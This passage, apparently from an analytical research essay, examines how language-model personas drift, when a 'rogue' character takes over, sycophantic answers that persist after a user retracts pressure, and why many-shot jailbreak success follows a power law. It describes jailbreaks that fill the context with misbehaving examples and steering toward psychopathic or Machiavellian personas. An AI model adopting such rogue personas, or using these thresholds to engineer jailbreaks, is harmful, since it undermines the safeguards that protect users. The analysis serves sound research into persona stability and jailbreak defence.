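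The plain posterior doesn't easily explain this decline. A longer story contains more evidence about the character, and an ideal predictor that continues its own text shouldn't, on average, move away from that character. The decline would make sense if characters can change, if there is a pull toward some other state, or if the model makes mistakes and each slightly wrong action becomes part of the evidence for the next.

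*Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that over long dialogues, models assigned a persona drifted toward their behaviour without one. The personas faded less when the dialogue was about the persona than when it had some other goal. This drift suggests a pull toward the default character, but accumulating evidence could also explain it, because helping someone with a task is typical Assistant behaviour and so keeps adding evidence for the Assistant. The same ambiguity applies to the coding and writing conversations in which Lu and colleagues found that models stayed near the Assistant.

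When a coding session becomes too long, the software compacts it, replacing much of the earlier conversation with a summary. *ContextEcho* rates how assistant-like a model's answers are from 0 to 3, using questions such as which programming language it likes best. Across 169 compactions, the average change in drift was only −0.03. If the drift depended on a large accumulation of old text, one would expect compaction to reduce it.

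However, the drift was already present a tenth of the way through the sessions and then declined slightly instead of accumulating. Shuffled sessions and text from unrelated ones had similar effects, so a fairly small amount of coding text may be enough to cause the drift, and the context still contains some after a compaction. The size of the drift is also uncertain, because the five judge models' scores differed even on whether it was positive on average.

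In *ContextEcho*, a 78-token reminder restored scores to near the maximum for almost all models. The models could simply have been following an instruction rather than returning to the Assistant persona, because the reminder included a statement that the model has no aesthetic preferences, and the test questions were about preferences. On separate tests of output format, a similarly structured reminder that didn't mention the persona worked just as well.

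### What brought Paul back

Fraile Navarro's experiments with the Paul persona come closest to a direct test. Without Paul's description, 37 of 40 sessions went wrong in some way after the heartbeat messages. Supplying the description again when the user sent a greeting prevented this in 10 of 10 sessions.

The user's objection was far less effective, restoring ordinary conversation in only 13 of the 37 sessions, although the user told the agent plainly that the two were talking on Discord. One agent dismissed it as "Still a conversation between [the user] and Paul — not for me." That inference is reasonable for an agent that has already concluded it isn't Paul. The same message can be weak evidence or none, depending on how the model interprets the conversation so far.

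Again, an agent could converse normally without having returned to the Paul character. After a greeting that didn't name Paul, none of the ten agents treated Paul as somebody else, but all ten said they were Claude when asked who was speaking.

Either a pull toward Claude or a high prior for Claude could explain these switches. The sessions with a rich human exchange might have distinguished between the two explanations, because in them the agent was still Paul after the description was gone. But the test covered only the next turn. At the illustrative rates of change, one turn would move the probability only 12% of the way to its resting value, so a pull of that strength would have been hard to detect.

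### When a user withdraws a false claim

*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) has a cleaner design, though it tests factual answers rather than personas. A simulated user pushed a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question with growing insistence, then withdrew it. Shnaidman compared the probability the model assigned to that answer afterwards with the probability it assigned in a fresh conversation. The experiment used seven open models and two sets of 500 questions, for 14 combinations of model and question set.

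Asking the models to ignore the earlier pressure often left much of its effect in place. For Mistral 7B, the wrong answer remained 25 percentage points more probable than in a fresh conversation on one set of questions and 66 points more probable on the other. Some larger models recovered almost fully on the first set but not on the second. While the old messages stayed in the context, retractions, stronger instructions and requests to check the answer restored the original behaviour, by a strict standard, in only two or three of the 14 combinations.

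Removing all the messages that contained pressure restored the character in all 14 combinations. This was almost guaranteed, because the model was then answering a nearly fresh question. Removing only some of them was more informative. It helped but did not fully restore the character, so the remaining messages still had an effect. Replacing the history with a neutral summary restored the character in 11 combinations.

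Shnaidman tested the models immediately after the withdrawal, so the test could have missed a slow, unaided recovery. The weak effect of retractions isn't ideal Bayesian behaviour either. A careful reader would stop counting someone's earlier claims once that person said "I was wrong earlier". The models behaved more as if they added up the weight of every message and counted the retraction as a small amount of opposing evidence.

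Stronger opposing evidence outweighed the user's pressure. When Shnaidman left the whole history in place and added trusted information from the question sets, average accuracy rose from 37% to 93%, and the models followed the user's wrong answer in 4% of cases, down from 41%.

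## How much pressure it takes to change the character

In Shnaidman's experiments, trusted information outweighed a user's earlier pressure even though that pressure stayed in the context. If personas also depend on accumulated evidence, a second character should become more probable than the first once the amount of contrary text passes a threshold. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues derived a formula for this threshold in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* and tested it on several open models. Its predictions are accurate, but they cover pressure in only one direction. The two explanations differ more in what they predict when the pressure reverses, and there is much less evidence about that case.

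### A formula for the threshold

The formula gives the log odds that the model is writing as the target persona. As in the plain Bayesian model, these equal the log prior odds plus the evidence in the text. The log prior odds, b, are negative for a persona that the model rarely adopts. N is the number of examples in the context, each showing the persona answering a question.

If every example carried the same evidence, the total would grow in proportion to N. In practice later examples add less. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the nth example adds A/n^α, where A is the evidence from the first example and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the additions shrink. This is the power law known from many-shot jailbreaks, and they take it from earlier experiments instead of deriving it from Bayes's rule. The total is approximately

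A/1^α + A/2^α + … + A/N^α ≈ [A / (1 − α)] × N^(1−α)

The N examples contribute γN^(1−α) to the log odds, where γ = A / (1 − α). When α is 0, γ is the log likelihood ratio of one example.

The formula also covers steering, which means adding a fixed direction to the model's activations. To find the direction, the researchers averaged the activations at one layer for answers that match the persona and subtracted the average for answers that don't. They then added m times this direction while the model was answering, with negative values of m pushing away from the persona. If the model represents the persona as a direction, each unit of m should change the log odds by the same amount, a, whatever the text. The complete formula is

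log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

At the threshold the log odds are zero, so γN^(1−α) must equal −(a·m + b). Solving for N gives

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

If a·m + b is already positive, the persona is ahead before the first example and there is no threshold to cross. (An intermediate equation in the paper has minus signs that would make the persona less probable with every example, but the final formula is right.)

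### What the prior and α do to the threshold

Suppose γ is 1.10, the value of one curt reply in the earlier example with the rogue character. The thresholds are then:

| Prior odds of the rogue character | Threshold with α = 0 | Threshold with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 99 | 4.2 examples | 17.5 examples |
| 1 to 9,999 | 8.4 examples | 70 examples |

Making the rogue character about a hundred times rarer doubles the threshold when all examples count equally, but quadruples it when α is 0.5. Training that only lowers a character's prior therefore protects better than the plain model predicts, though a long enough context still overcomes that protection.

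When α is above 0, steering away from the rogue character raises the threshold more than the same amount of steering toward it lowers the threshold. If a is 1, the prior odds are 1 to 99 and α is 0.5, the threshold without steering is 17.5 examples. One unit of steering toward the rogue character lowers it to 10.7, and one unit away raises it to 25.9.

The value of α also determines how sudden the switch looks. With prior odds of 1 to 99 and an α of 0, the rogue character's probability climbs from 10% to 90% within four examples. With an α of 0.5, the same climb starts at about the fifth example and ends at about the 38th. Researchers often plot such results on a logarithmic axis, where this slower climb still looks like a steep S, but someone reading the conversation would see a gradual change.

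### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas that post-training normally suppresses. One was psychopathic, one Machiavellian and one narcissistic, while a fourth believed in moral nihilism and a fifth believed that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?", and the answer matching the persona was yes for half of them and no for the other half. The researchers put up to 128 of these questions, with the persona's answers, in the context and measured the probability of the matching answer to a new question. They used 25 numbers of examples and 33 steering strengths, with 100 random sets of examples for each combination.

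For every model and persona, they fitted the four numbers a, b, γ and α to 725 averages. To check the predictions, they repeatedly left out about three neighbouring steering strengths, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the missing results. The correlations were:

| Model | Persona-matching behaviour | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
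| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Llama-3.1-70B also reached 0.98 for behaviour, and it adopted the personas after only a few examples. The formula did less well (0.87) on traits the model already tends to express, such as an interest in science.

The best evidence in these results is that the effects of steering and examples are additive. A single value of a was enough across the whole range, so a unit of steering counted as much after 50 examples as after two. Strengthening the steering shifted the S-shaped curve to the left or right, as the formula predicts.

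The correlations are less impressive than they look. The researchers mostly tested the formula on steering strengths that lay between those they had used to fit it, so the correlations don't show that it can predict results for a new persona or a longer context. Curves that all rise from near 0 to near 1 also tend to correlate strongly. And the formula doesn't need to be about beliefs, since it is a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, with steering strength and a power of the number of examples as its inputs. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) applies the same threshold formula to models that learn the structure of a graph from their context, a task that involves no character.

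If the model switched abruptly in each set of examples, but at a different point each time, the average of 100 sets would still be a smooth S-shaped curve. Bigelow and colleagues say that the formula fits averages better than individual results. It therefore predicts roughly when a typical context will change the character, but not how the change happens in any one conversation.

The formula also breaks down under strong steering. A large positive m should make the matching answer almost certain, but its probability moved toward 50%, which is chance for a yes-or-no question, even when the context contained many examples. The researchers suggest that strong steering pushes the activations outside the region where the linear rule holds. The fits apparently leave out the four strongest settings. In some models, such as phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect on behaviour.

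Comparing one persona only with its absence is another limitation, because a push toward one character may affect several others. *Stories in Space* (2026) found that steering a model toward sadness while it read a story also changed how strongly it registered anger. When there are many characters, the one that takes over may not be the one whose threshold was calculated.

### Whether steering really changes the prior

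Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change in the prior because it adds the same constant to the log odds whatever the text. But a real prior also affects how a belief responds to later evidence. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined this by steering models toward the prediction that a particular record of coin tosses would have produced, then showing them 16 new tosses.

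In two models with 8 billion parameters, the new tosses erased the steered prediction, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. An ideal observer whose prediction rested on 64 tosses would have kept about 80% of it. The steered prediction survived in a third model, which stores most of its earlier text differently. The steering concerned a coin, not a persona, so these results don't directly contradict the threshold formula. But steering can evidently reproduce a prior's effect on the next answer without reproducing its resistance to new evidence.

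The same experiments suggest that a persona's resistance to change depends on how the context established it. An ideal observer treats a list of 64 tosses and a summary of their counts as identical evidence. But nine models with up to 397 billion parameters responded to new tosses as if the list contained between 20 and 53 tosses and the summary between 9 and 151. When the models first wrote out the counts, they treated both forms as between 58 and 67 tosses. By analogy, fifty replies in a pirate's voice and a one-line instruction to be a pirate might produce the same next reply but take very different amounts of text to undo.

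### Why a sudden switch fits both explanations

In the Bayesian explanation, the posterior changes fastest when two characters are equally probable. A system with two attractors jumps to the other one when steady pressure eliminates the one it is in. Both explanations therefore involve a threshold, near which a little more evidence or pressure can change the character.

Researchers have also derived threshold formulas by modeling the dynamics of text generation. *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025) starts from a simplified version of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from earlier tokens. Each new token the model writes changes the combined result. The output switches from good to bad when that result aligns more closely with the bad output than with the good one. The paper describes good output that later turns bad as a "metastable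 attractor", a state that holds for a while before giving way to a more stable one.

A later version, *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026), correctly predicted whether the switch would come early or late in 15 of 16 cases, after leaving out two close to the boundary. This is an easier test than predicting the number of examples. However, the formula also predicts that a run of good outputs can itself bring on the bad one, because of how the good outputs change the combined result. In the plain Bayesian model, by contrast, every good output is evidence for the good character and postpones the switch.

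Tests of what happens after the switch or just before it are more useful. The next table gives the predictions for a case where the prior odds are 1 to 99, every rogue reply adds 1.10 to the log odds and every ordinary reply subtracts 1.10. The column for changing characters uses the earlier illustrative rates of a 2% chance per turn of turning rogue and a 10% chance of turning back. The last column assumes the replies exert enough pressure to move the conversation from one attractor to the other.

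| | Fixed characters | Changing characters | Two attractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replies needed to undo 8 rogue ones | 4 | 2 | A certain number |
| Ordinary replies needed to undo 50 rogue ones | 46 | 2 | About the same number |
| Result of 50 rogue replies, then 50 ordinary ones | 1% rogue | 1% rogue | Assistant |
| Result of 50 ordinary replies, then 50 rogue ones | 1% rogue | 95% rogue | Rogue |
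| Recovery from a small push as steady pressure rises | None at any level | Stays near 12% of the distance per turn | Becomes slower |

### Is the way back longer than the way in?

The equation with two attractors showed hysteresis, a gap between the pressure that causes a switch and the lower pressure at which the switch reverses. *Self-organization, Memory and Learning* (2025), a paper on how materials retain traces of past forces, describes the simplest case as a unit with two switching thresholds. Between the thresholds, the unit can be in either of two states, and its history determines which.

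If the model weighs evidence between fixed characters, only the balance of evidence matters. The rogue character takes over when rogue replies outnumber ordinary ones by more than 4.2, and it loses control when the surplus falls below 4.2 again. If the characters are two attractors, the rogue character should persist even when the surplus falls well below the level at which it took over.

Adding rogue examples to a prompt and then deleting them can't reveal hysteresis, because the same prompt gives the same probabilities whether examples are being added or removed. Any hysteresis must come from text that stays in the context, especially the model's own replies. Steering would be a convenient source of pressure because it leaves no text behind. One could increase it in steps, let the model write a few replies at each step, and then decrease it again. The model would switch back late under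 either explanation, since its own rogue replies count as evidence in a Bayesian update too. But under the Bayesian explanation with fixed characters, the delay would grow with every rogue reply, whereas with two attractors it would soon stop growing.

No experiment of this kind appears to have been published on a persona. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) measures hysteresis, the gap between the way down and the way back, but in an agent whose designers gave it a separate emotional state with built-in inertia. The gap grew from 4.36 to 21.19 as they made that state more persistent, and was zero by construction when the agent had no such state. This confirms that the measure works, but the hysteresis is in the added software.

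Other studies test whether pressure still affects the model after it ends. Shnaidman defines "hysteresis" as the extra probability that a wrong answer keeps after the user withdraws it. In the five combinations of model and question set with the largest effects, this averaged 46 percentage points. It fell to 41 points when Shnaidman deleted the user's most insistent message from the context, to 28 when the moderately insistent one was deleted too, and to zero when none was left. So the weakest suggestion and the model's reply to it were enough to produce more than half of the effect. This may be because later messages that repeat a claim add little new evidence. The experiments don't separate the effect of the user's messages from that of the model's own earlier answers, and hysteresis would come from the model's answers.

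A personality instruction can also keep some influence after it is replaced. *Modeling Complex Behaviors* (2026) gave models that handle both images and text one personality, then replaced it with another during the conversation. The second personality took effect, but usually less strongly than when it was there from the start. A model told to be closed to new experience scored 1.0 for openness on a personality questionnaire when it had that instruction from the start, and 2.3 when the instruction replaced a different one. Summed evidence predicts this kind of compromise, whereas two attractors would more naturally produce either the full new personality or the old one.

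*Layered Mutability* (2026), a pilot study, edited an agent's description of itself, let the agent collect 50 memories under the edited version, and then restored the original description. The agent's responses didn't return to what they had been. The memories may have preserved the change, but almost any change to the context alters a model's wording, and the study couldn't separate the two causes. For Claude Haiku 4.5, restoring the description moved the meaning of the responses even further from that of the original responses, which a lingering effect of the edit alone wouldn't explain.

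Lu and colleagues used 15,000 user messages per model to predict how close the model's next reply in an ordinary conversation would be to the Assistant persona. This seemed to depend most on the latest user message and less on how close the model had been previously. That result is hard to reconcile with either a heavy accumulation of old evidence or a deep attractor basin, although the latest message also reflects where the conversation has been going.

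### Does the order of the evidence matter?

The plain posterior treats characters as fixed and replies as independent, so the order of the replies should not matter. Comparing 50 rogue replies followed by 50 ordinary ones with the same replies in the opposite order would test this directly. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026) reports the closest published experiment. When a context contained equal numbers of two kinds of examples, the latest ones had the most influence in three of four models, and order made little difference in the fourth.

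Classification tasks can show a far more extreme preference for recent text. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) describes a model that saw eight labelled examples, seven of which pointed to the wrong kind of answer. When the one corrective example came last, accuracy rose from 0% to 100%, and when it came first, it had no effect. If the model were summing equally weighted evidence, the order would make no difference.

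But the most recent text doesn't always have the most influence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed the same piece of evidence at different positions among neutral items and found that it changed four models' stated beliefs most when it came first. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), rearranging twelve examples didn't change the average result, because some parts of the network gave more weight to later examples and other parts cancelled this out. Training can also reduce order effects. The models in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) gave the same results when the researchers shuffled the evidence.

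A model's own early commitments may explain why first impressions sometimes last. In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini models ambiguous requests for writing, plans and code, with a clarification either before or after the request. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 50% of tasks when the clarification came first and 43% when the ambiguous request came first. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 55% and 46%. Outputs often kept traces of the abandoned interpretation, especially in code, where later parts can depend on an early assumption. Explicitly telling the models to discard the earlier interpretation reduced these traces.

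These results count against a posterior that weighs all text equally. They don't favour attractors over a posterior that allows the character to change, since both predict that 50 recent replies can outweigh 50 older ones. Adding a long neutral passage after the last block of replies would help separate the two explanations. The probabilities should drift back toward their resting values if the posterior allows change, whereas with two attractors the conversation should stay where the last block left it.

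### Do conversations fluctuate more before a switch?

In the equation with two attractors, recovery from small disturbances became about ten times slower just before the switch, an effect called critical slowing down. *TokaMind for Power Grid* (2026) explains that the usual signs are that fluctuations grow and each measurement more closely resembles the one before. Researchers have used these signs as early warnings of changes in ecosystems and of epileptic seizures. For small random disturbances in the equation, the variance is inversely proportional to the recovery rate, so the variance should grow about tenfold.

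Larger fluctuations alone wouldn't show that a persona is an attractor. In the example with curt replies, the rogue character's probability also moved most near the threshold, although nothing pulled the conversation back. Each curt reply changes the log-odds by the same amount throughout, so log-odds are a better scale for detecting growing fluctuations.

Slower recovery under pressure better distinguishes attractor dynamics from Bayesian evidence accumulation. In a Bayesian model that allows the character to change, a small displacement shrinks at almost the same rate without pressure as with just enough pressure to make the two characters equally probable. One could test this by holding a conversation at several levels of steering, inserting one out-of-character sentence at each level, and measuring how many turns its effect lasts.

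The nearest existing test, *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence* (2026), compared discussions between Wikipedia editors that ended in a personal attack with others that stayed civil, and looked at how the variance of several language measures changed over the last five turns. The two groups differed only slightly, with effect sizes between 0.20 and 0.36 standard deviations, and variance tended to fall in both. The paper attributes the fall to a peak in variance before the switch, but a theory that predicts rising variance needs stronger support. Nobody seems to have published the same test on a language model's persona.

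### Shifts in longer conversations

Outside such experiments, people rarely fill a context with a hundred examples of a persona, but they do argue with a model or have it read things. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects the opinions that models express and the actions they choose. They asked each model a question, gave it a task that added text to its context, and then asked again. To measure behaviour, they had the models choose between actions or software tools that implied a position, such as booking a vegan restaurant.

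In one task, two models from different companies debated a moral dilemma or a safety question for ten rounds. In another, a model read up to 80,000 words by political or historical figures before answering questions on topics such as gun control. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed:

| Model | Stated belief, after debate | Behaviour, after debate | Stated belief, after reading | Behaviour, after reading |
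|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 25.6% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 23.3% |

The debate figures probably overstate how much opinions change in everyday use, because the researchers favoured questions on which models from different companies disagree. A changed opinion isn't necessarily a changed character either, since the same character can be persuaded by a good argument. The reading results are a little more relevant to personas. Reading tended to move stated beliefs toward the politics of the source. After reading conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers on a selected set of topics. When the researchers blacked out the sentences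 most relevant to each topic, it still changed between 83% and 90%. The overall character of the text seems to have mattered more than its particular facts or arguments, as one would expect if the model were inferring what sort of person it should write as.

The models' stated beliefs and behaviour often changed by different amounts. After a debate, GPT-5 changed more of its stated beliefs than of its actions, and Claude Sonnet 4 did the reverse. When one model tried to persuade another, stated beliefs changed mostly in the first few rounds, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on. The choice of persuasive technique affected stated beliefs but had no detectable effect on behaviour. Geng and colleagues measured these changes immediately afterwards, so they don't know how long any of the changes last.

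If one posterior over characters determined everything a model writes, its statements and actions should change together, though not necessarily by the same amount. The coin experiments suggest why they may not change together. Li and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B a list of tosses strongly affected which outcome the model wrote next but hardly affected its stated estimate of the coin's bias. Telling the model the bias strongly affected the stated estimate but hardly affected the next outcome. Different kinds of text can evidently influence different outputs, so a conversation might change what a model says about itself without changing how it acts, or the reverse.

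Assigned personas also show this gap between how models describe themselves and how they behave. *Stable Personas* (2026) had models play people with different levels of ADHD symptoms for 18 turns. The models' answers to a symptom questionnaire barely changed, but observers saw the more pronounced personas fade during the conversation. A later study, *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), found the same gap in simulated students, but much less fading when the conversation followed a script. Bigelow and colleagues' thresholds also come from a questionnaire, so the number of examples needed to change a model's answers about itself may differ from the number needed to change its behavior.

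## Why jailbreak success follows a power law

The exponent α in the threshold formula comes from experiments on jailbreaks, which get a model to write things it was trained to refuse. One type of jailbreak fills the context with examples of an assistant misbehaving, and in 2024 researchers at Anthropic found that its effect follows a power law. In its simplest form, neither explanation of persona stability predicts a power law. A posterior over two fixed characters and a system settling into an attractor both converge exponentially, which is much faster.

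### What the 2024 experiments found

Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, measured the negative log-likelihood of unwanted replies and averaged it over many requests. Unlike a success rate, this measure shows progress even while the model still refuses almost every time. With n examples in the context, it followed the formula

C × n^(−α) + K

C sets the starting level, α sets the speed of the decline, and K sets the floor that the curve approaches as examples are added. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with slope −α. On questions about malign personality traits, the curves for all five models tested (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B) became straight in this way once there were enough examples.

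In ordinary in-context learning, the pretrained model behind Claude 2.0 also improved along power laws on six sets of harmless questions, such as trivia and logic problems. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for general readers, therefore describes the jailbreak as a special case of in-context learning.

Further training raised C but did not reduce α and barely changed K. This was true of both supervised training and reinforcement learning, and also when Anil and colleagues trained models specifically to respond well to contexts full of bad examples. Good examples, by contrast, stopped having any effect after enough supervised training of this kind. That makes sense in Bayesian terms, because if a model already assigns high probability to good replies, more examples of them don't change its predictions.

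Raising C can still add a lot of protection. If α is 0.5, doubling C quadruples the number of examples needed to reach the same level. If α is 0.1, doubling C multiplies that number by about a thousand.

The evidence for a power law is stronger for the personality questions than for complete harmful replies. On the personality questions, the negative log-likelihood fell by orders of magnitude, a range wide enough to reveal a poor fit. For complete harmful replies, which contain many tokens, it stayed between roughly 400 and 560 as the number of examples rose from 1 to 64. Almost any smooth curve looks straight over such a narrow range. A power law that falls from 560 to 400 passes through 473 at eight examples, while a decline proportional to log n passes through 480.

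### What newer models show

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of α for the leading models of 2026. Measuring it requires the probabilities of particular replies, which companies do not always release. Anil and colleagues had to leave out Google DeepMind's models for this reason.

Smaller recent models are still susceptible to in-context jailbreaks. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) studied models that handle both text and images, including the Qwen3-VL family. They assume that a model has one safe and one harmful mode, and that the log odds of the harmful mode grow in proportion to the number of examples. These assumptions predict an S-shaped curve for the success rate, and they report that their results agree with it.

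But a power law can also produce an S-shaped success rate. If the negative log-likelihood of a reply is 10/n after n examples, the model gives that reply 0.005% of the time after one example, 37% after ten and 90% after a hundred. These rates form an S-shaped curve when the horizontal axis is logarithmic. The two formulas differ most when success is nearly certain, where success rates do very little to distinguish them.

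Zhang and colleagues also subtract a penalty for each pair of similar examples. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of examples, so with a constant penalty the total evidence would rise to a peak and then fall. The penalty would therefore not turn their curve into a power law.

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) offers a rival explanation, in which the examples act as a kind of temporary training. They gradually shift the model's internal representation of a request away from the region associated with refusal, much as fine-tuning on the same examples might. The paper's defence greatly reduced the success of many-shot attacks on open and commercial models.

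Results on harmless tasks vary. *Video models are in-context learners* (2026) fits power laws to the errors of video models, and in one case the error fell by 5.9% with each doubling of the examples. That corresponds to an exponent of about 0.09, at which halving the error would take about 2,700 times as many examples. But the paper's significance test checks only whether the error falls, not whether another curve would fit better. In *MachineLearningLM* (2025), going from 8 to 512 examples improved GPT-5-mini's accuracy by about 4.7% and o3-mini's by 1.8%, and o3-mini's accuracy fell after 64 examples. So newer models do not all follow a steady power law, at least in accuracy.

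### Why two fixed characters give the wrong shape

Suppose again that the rogue character has a prior of 1% and that each example is three times as likely under it as under the Assistant. The next request is one that the rogue character always answers with a certain insult, while the Assistant never does. The probability of the insult is then the posterior of the rogue character, and its negative log-likelihood after n examples is

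log(1 + 99 / 3^n)

At first this is close to 4.60 − 1.10n, a declining straight line on ordinary axes. Once the rogue character is the more probable one, it is close to the exponential 99 / 3^n. The next table compares it with a power law that has an exponent of 1 and the same value at one example.

| Examples | Two fixed characters | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
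| 16 | 0.0000023 | 0.22 |
| 64 | 3 × 10^(−29) | 0.055 |

The curves are similar up to four examples. Between 4 and 16 examples, the first curve falls by a factor of about 350,000 and the power law by a factor of four. If the Assistant also gave the insult now and then, the first curve would start out flat but still end in exponential decay. Adding a fixed number of characters would not produce a power law either, because a sum of a few exponentials eventually follows the slowest one.

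The two-character model does explain the effect of training. With log prior odds b and evidence λ per example, the curve approaches e^(−b) × e^(−λn) when the number of examples n is large. If training lowers the prior odds, it multiplies this expression by a constant without changing its shape. This matches the results of Anil and colleagues, who found that training raised the power law's coefficient C but did not lower its exponent α.

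The equation with two attractors has the same difficulty. Near the rogue state, the remaining distance shrinks exponentially, as e^(−2t), where t is time. The distance to a state shrinks as a power law, 1/t, only when a conversation approaches the Assistant state from the far side at exactly the critical pressure of 0.385, where that state is about to vanish. It would be a strange coincidence if so many models and tasks sat at that point.

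### Evidence that counts for less and less

One fix is to let later examples carry less evidence, so that the total grows as γN^(1−α), as it already does in the threshold formula. The idea comes from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), where N was the number of training updates and the discount represented how much less a network learns from each update than an ideal Bayesian learner would.

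Explaining the power law by the discount is circular, because *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* assumes the power law to derive the discount. It then fits the exponent.

Nor does the finished formula give the power law back. If the log odds are b + γN^(1−α), the negative log-likelihood of the matching reply eventually approaches

e^(−b) × e^(−γN^(1−α))

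This is a stretched exponential, which falls more slowly than an ordinary exponential but faster than any power law. With α at 0.5 and γ at 1.10, it takes 256 examples to reach the value that the two-character model reached at 16. The formula can still predict thresholds well because they depend on the middle of the curve, not its end.

For a true power law, the odds against the rogue character must fall as n^(−α), so its log odds must grow as α log n. The nth example must then add about α/n to the log odds, which means the hundredth example contributes a hundredth as much as the first. The threshold formula discounts later examples less steeply. With α at 0.5 in that formula, the hundredth example still contributes a tenth as much as the first.

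### A continuous range of characters

An ideal predictor can't follow a slow power law if the rogue character was among its candidates from the start. The probability it gives to a whole series of replies is at least the character's prior times the probability that the character would write them. Its total excess negative log-likelihood, compared with a predictor that knew the character in advance, is therefore at most log(1/prior). With a prior of 1%, that is 4.6, however long the series. Under the power law in the table above, the total passes 21 by the 256th reply, and it grows without limit for any exponent of 1 or less. A model that produces such a curve must still be learning something that was not among its initial candidates.

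A continuous range of characters produces a power law. Suppose characters differ in d continuous traits, such as bluntness or honesty. After n examples, the remaining uncertainty about each trait is proportional to 1/√n. The loss from a small error grows with its square and comes to 1/(2n) per trait, so the total excess loss is d/(2n), a power law with an exponent of 1.

This is a real prediction, since the exponent follows from the theory. *Seer* (2026) mentions a 1993 review of similar 1/n results from several fields, including information theory and Bayesian statistics. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, gives a related bound from learning theory, which is close to 1/n when one of the rules available to the learner makes no errors.

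However, the formula d/(2n) has two faults as an explanation of the jailbreak results. First, it gives the same exponent for every model size, whereas Anil and colleagues found larger exponents for larger models in the Claude 2.0 family. (For two sets of harmless questions and an older model family, one exponent fitted every size.) Second, it doesn't depend on the prior, so training that only lowered the prior would leave the end of the curve where it was, but in the experiments the whole curve rose.

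The second fault disappears if the unwanted behaviour lies at the edge of the range. Let each character misbehave in a fixed share of its replies, anywhere from 0% to 100%, and let the model begin as though it had already seen 1 bad reply and 99 good ones. If every example in the context is bad, the probability that the next reply is bad becomes (1 + n) / (100 + n), and its negative log-likelihood is

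log(1 + 99 / (1 + n))

For large n this is close to 99/n. If training makes the starting point 1 bad reply and 999 good ones, the approximation becomes 999/n, so C rises about tenfold and the exponent stays at 1. The number of examples needed to make a bad reply as likely as a good one also rises about tenfold, from 98 to 998. With two fixed characters, making the rogue one ten times rarer adds only about two to the number of examples needed.

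The next table compares this with the stretched exponential, again starting from a 1% chance.

| Examples | Stretched exponential (evidence grows as √n) | Graded tendency to misbehave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 1.9 |
| 64 | 0.015 | 0.93 |
| 256 | 0.0000023 | 0.33 |

Even the second curve needs many examples to reach its final slope. A power law fitted to it between 16 and 64 examples would have an exponent of 0.53, and one fitted between 64 and 256 would have an exponent of 0.75. Different tasks and models could therefore appear to have different exponents even if all of them would eventually reach 1. But this can't explain exponents above 1. On the personality questions, a thousandfold fall between 2 and 128 examples would need an exponent of about 1.7.

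### Averaging over different learning rates

Published curves are averages over many requests, and an average can have a shape that none of its parts has. Suppose the excess for each request falls exponentially, as e^(−λn), but λ varies between requests. If the number of requests with a rate near λ is proportional to λ^(α−1) when λ is small, the average is proportional to

∫ e^(−λn) λ^(α−1) dλ = Γ(α) × n^(−α)

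where Γ(α), the gamma function, is a constant that does not depend on n. The quick requests soon drop out of the average, leaving it to depend more and more on the slow ones. For a gamma distribution of rates with scale s, Novikov gives the exact result, (1 + sn)^(−α).

That is the same formula as the "bounded" power law, C × (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, with n_c equal to 1/s. Anil and colleagues introduced the bounded power law because it fitted some data better when n was small. They gave no theoretical reason for it, but averaging over rates would be one.

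Averaging also reproduces the effect of training. If each request follows the two-character curve, log(1 + e^(B − λn)), where B is the log prior odds against the rogue character, substituting u for λn shows that the average is still Cn^(−α), and only C depends on B. When B is large, C grows roughly as B^(α+1). With α at 0.5, lowering the rogue character's prior from 1% to 0.01% would nearly triple C without changing the exponent.

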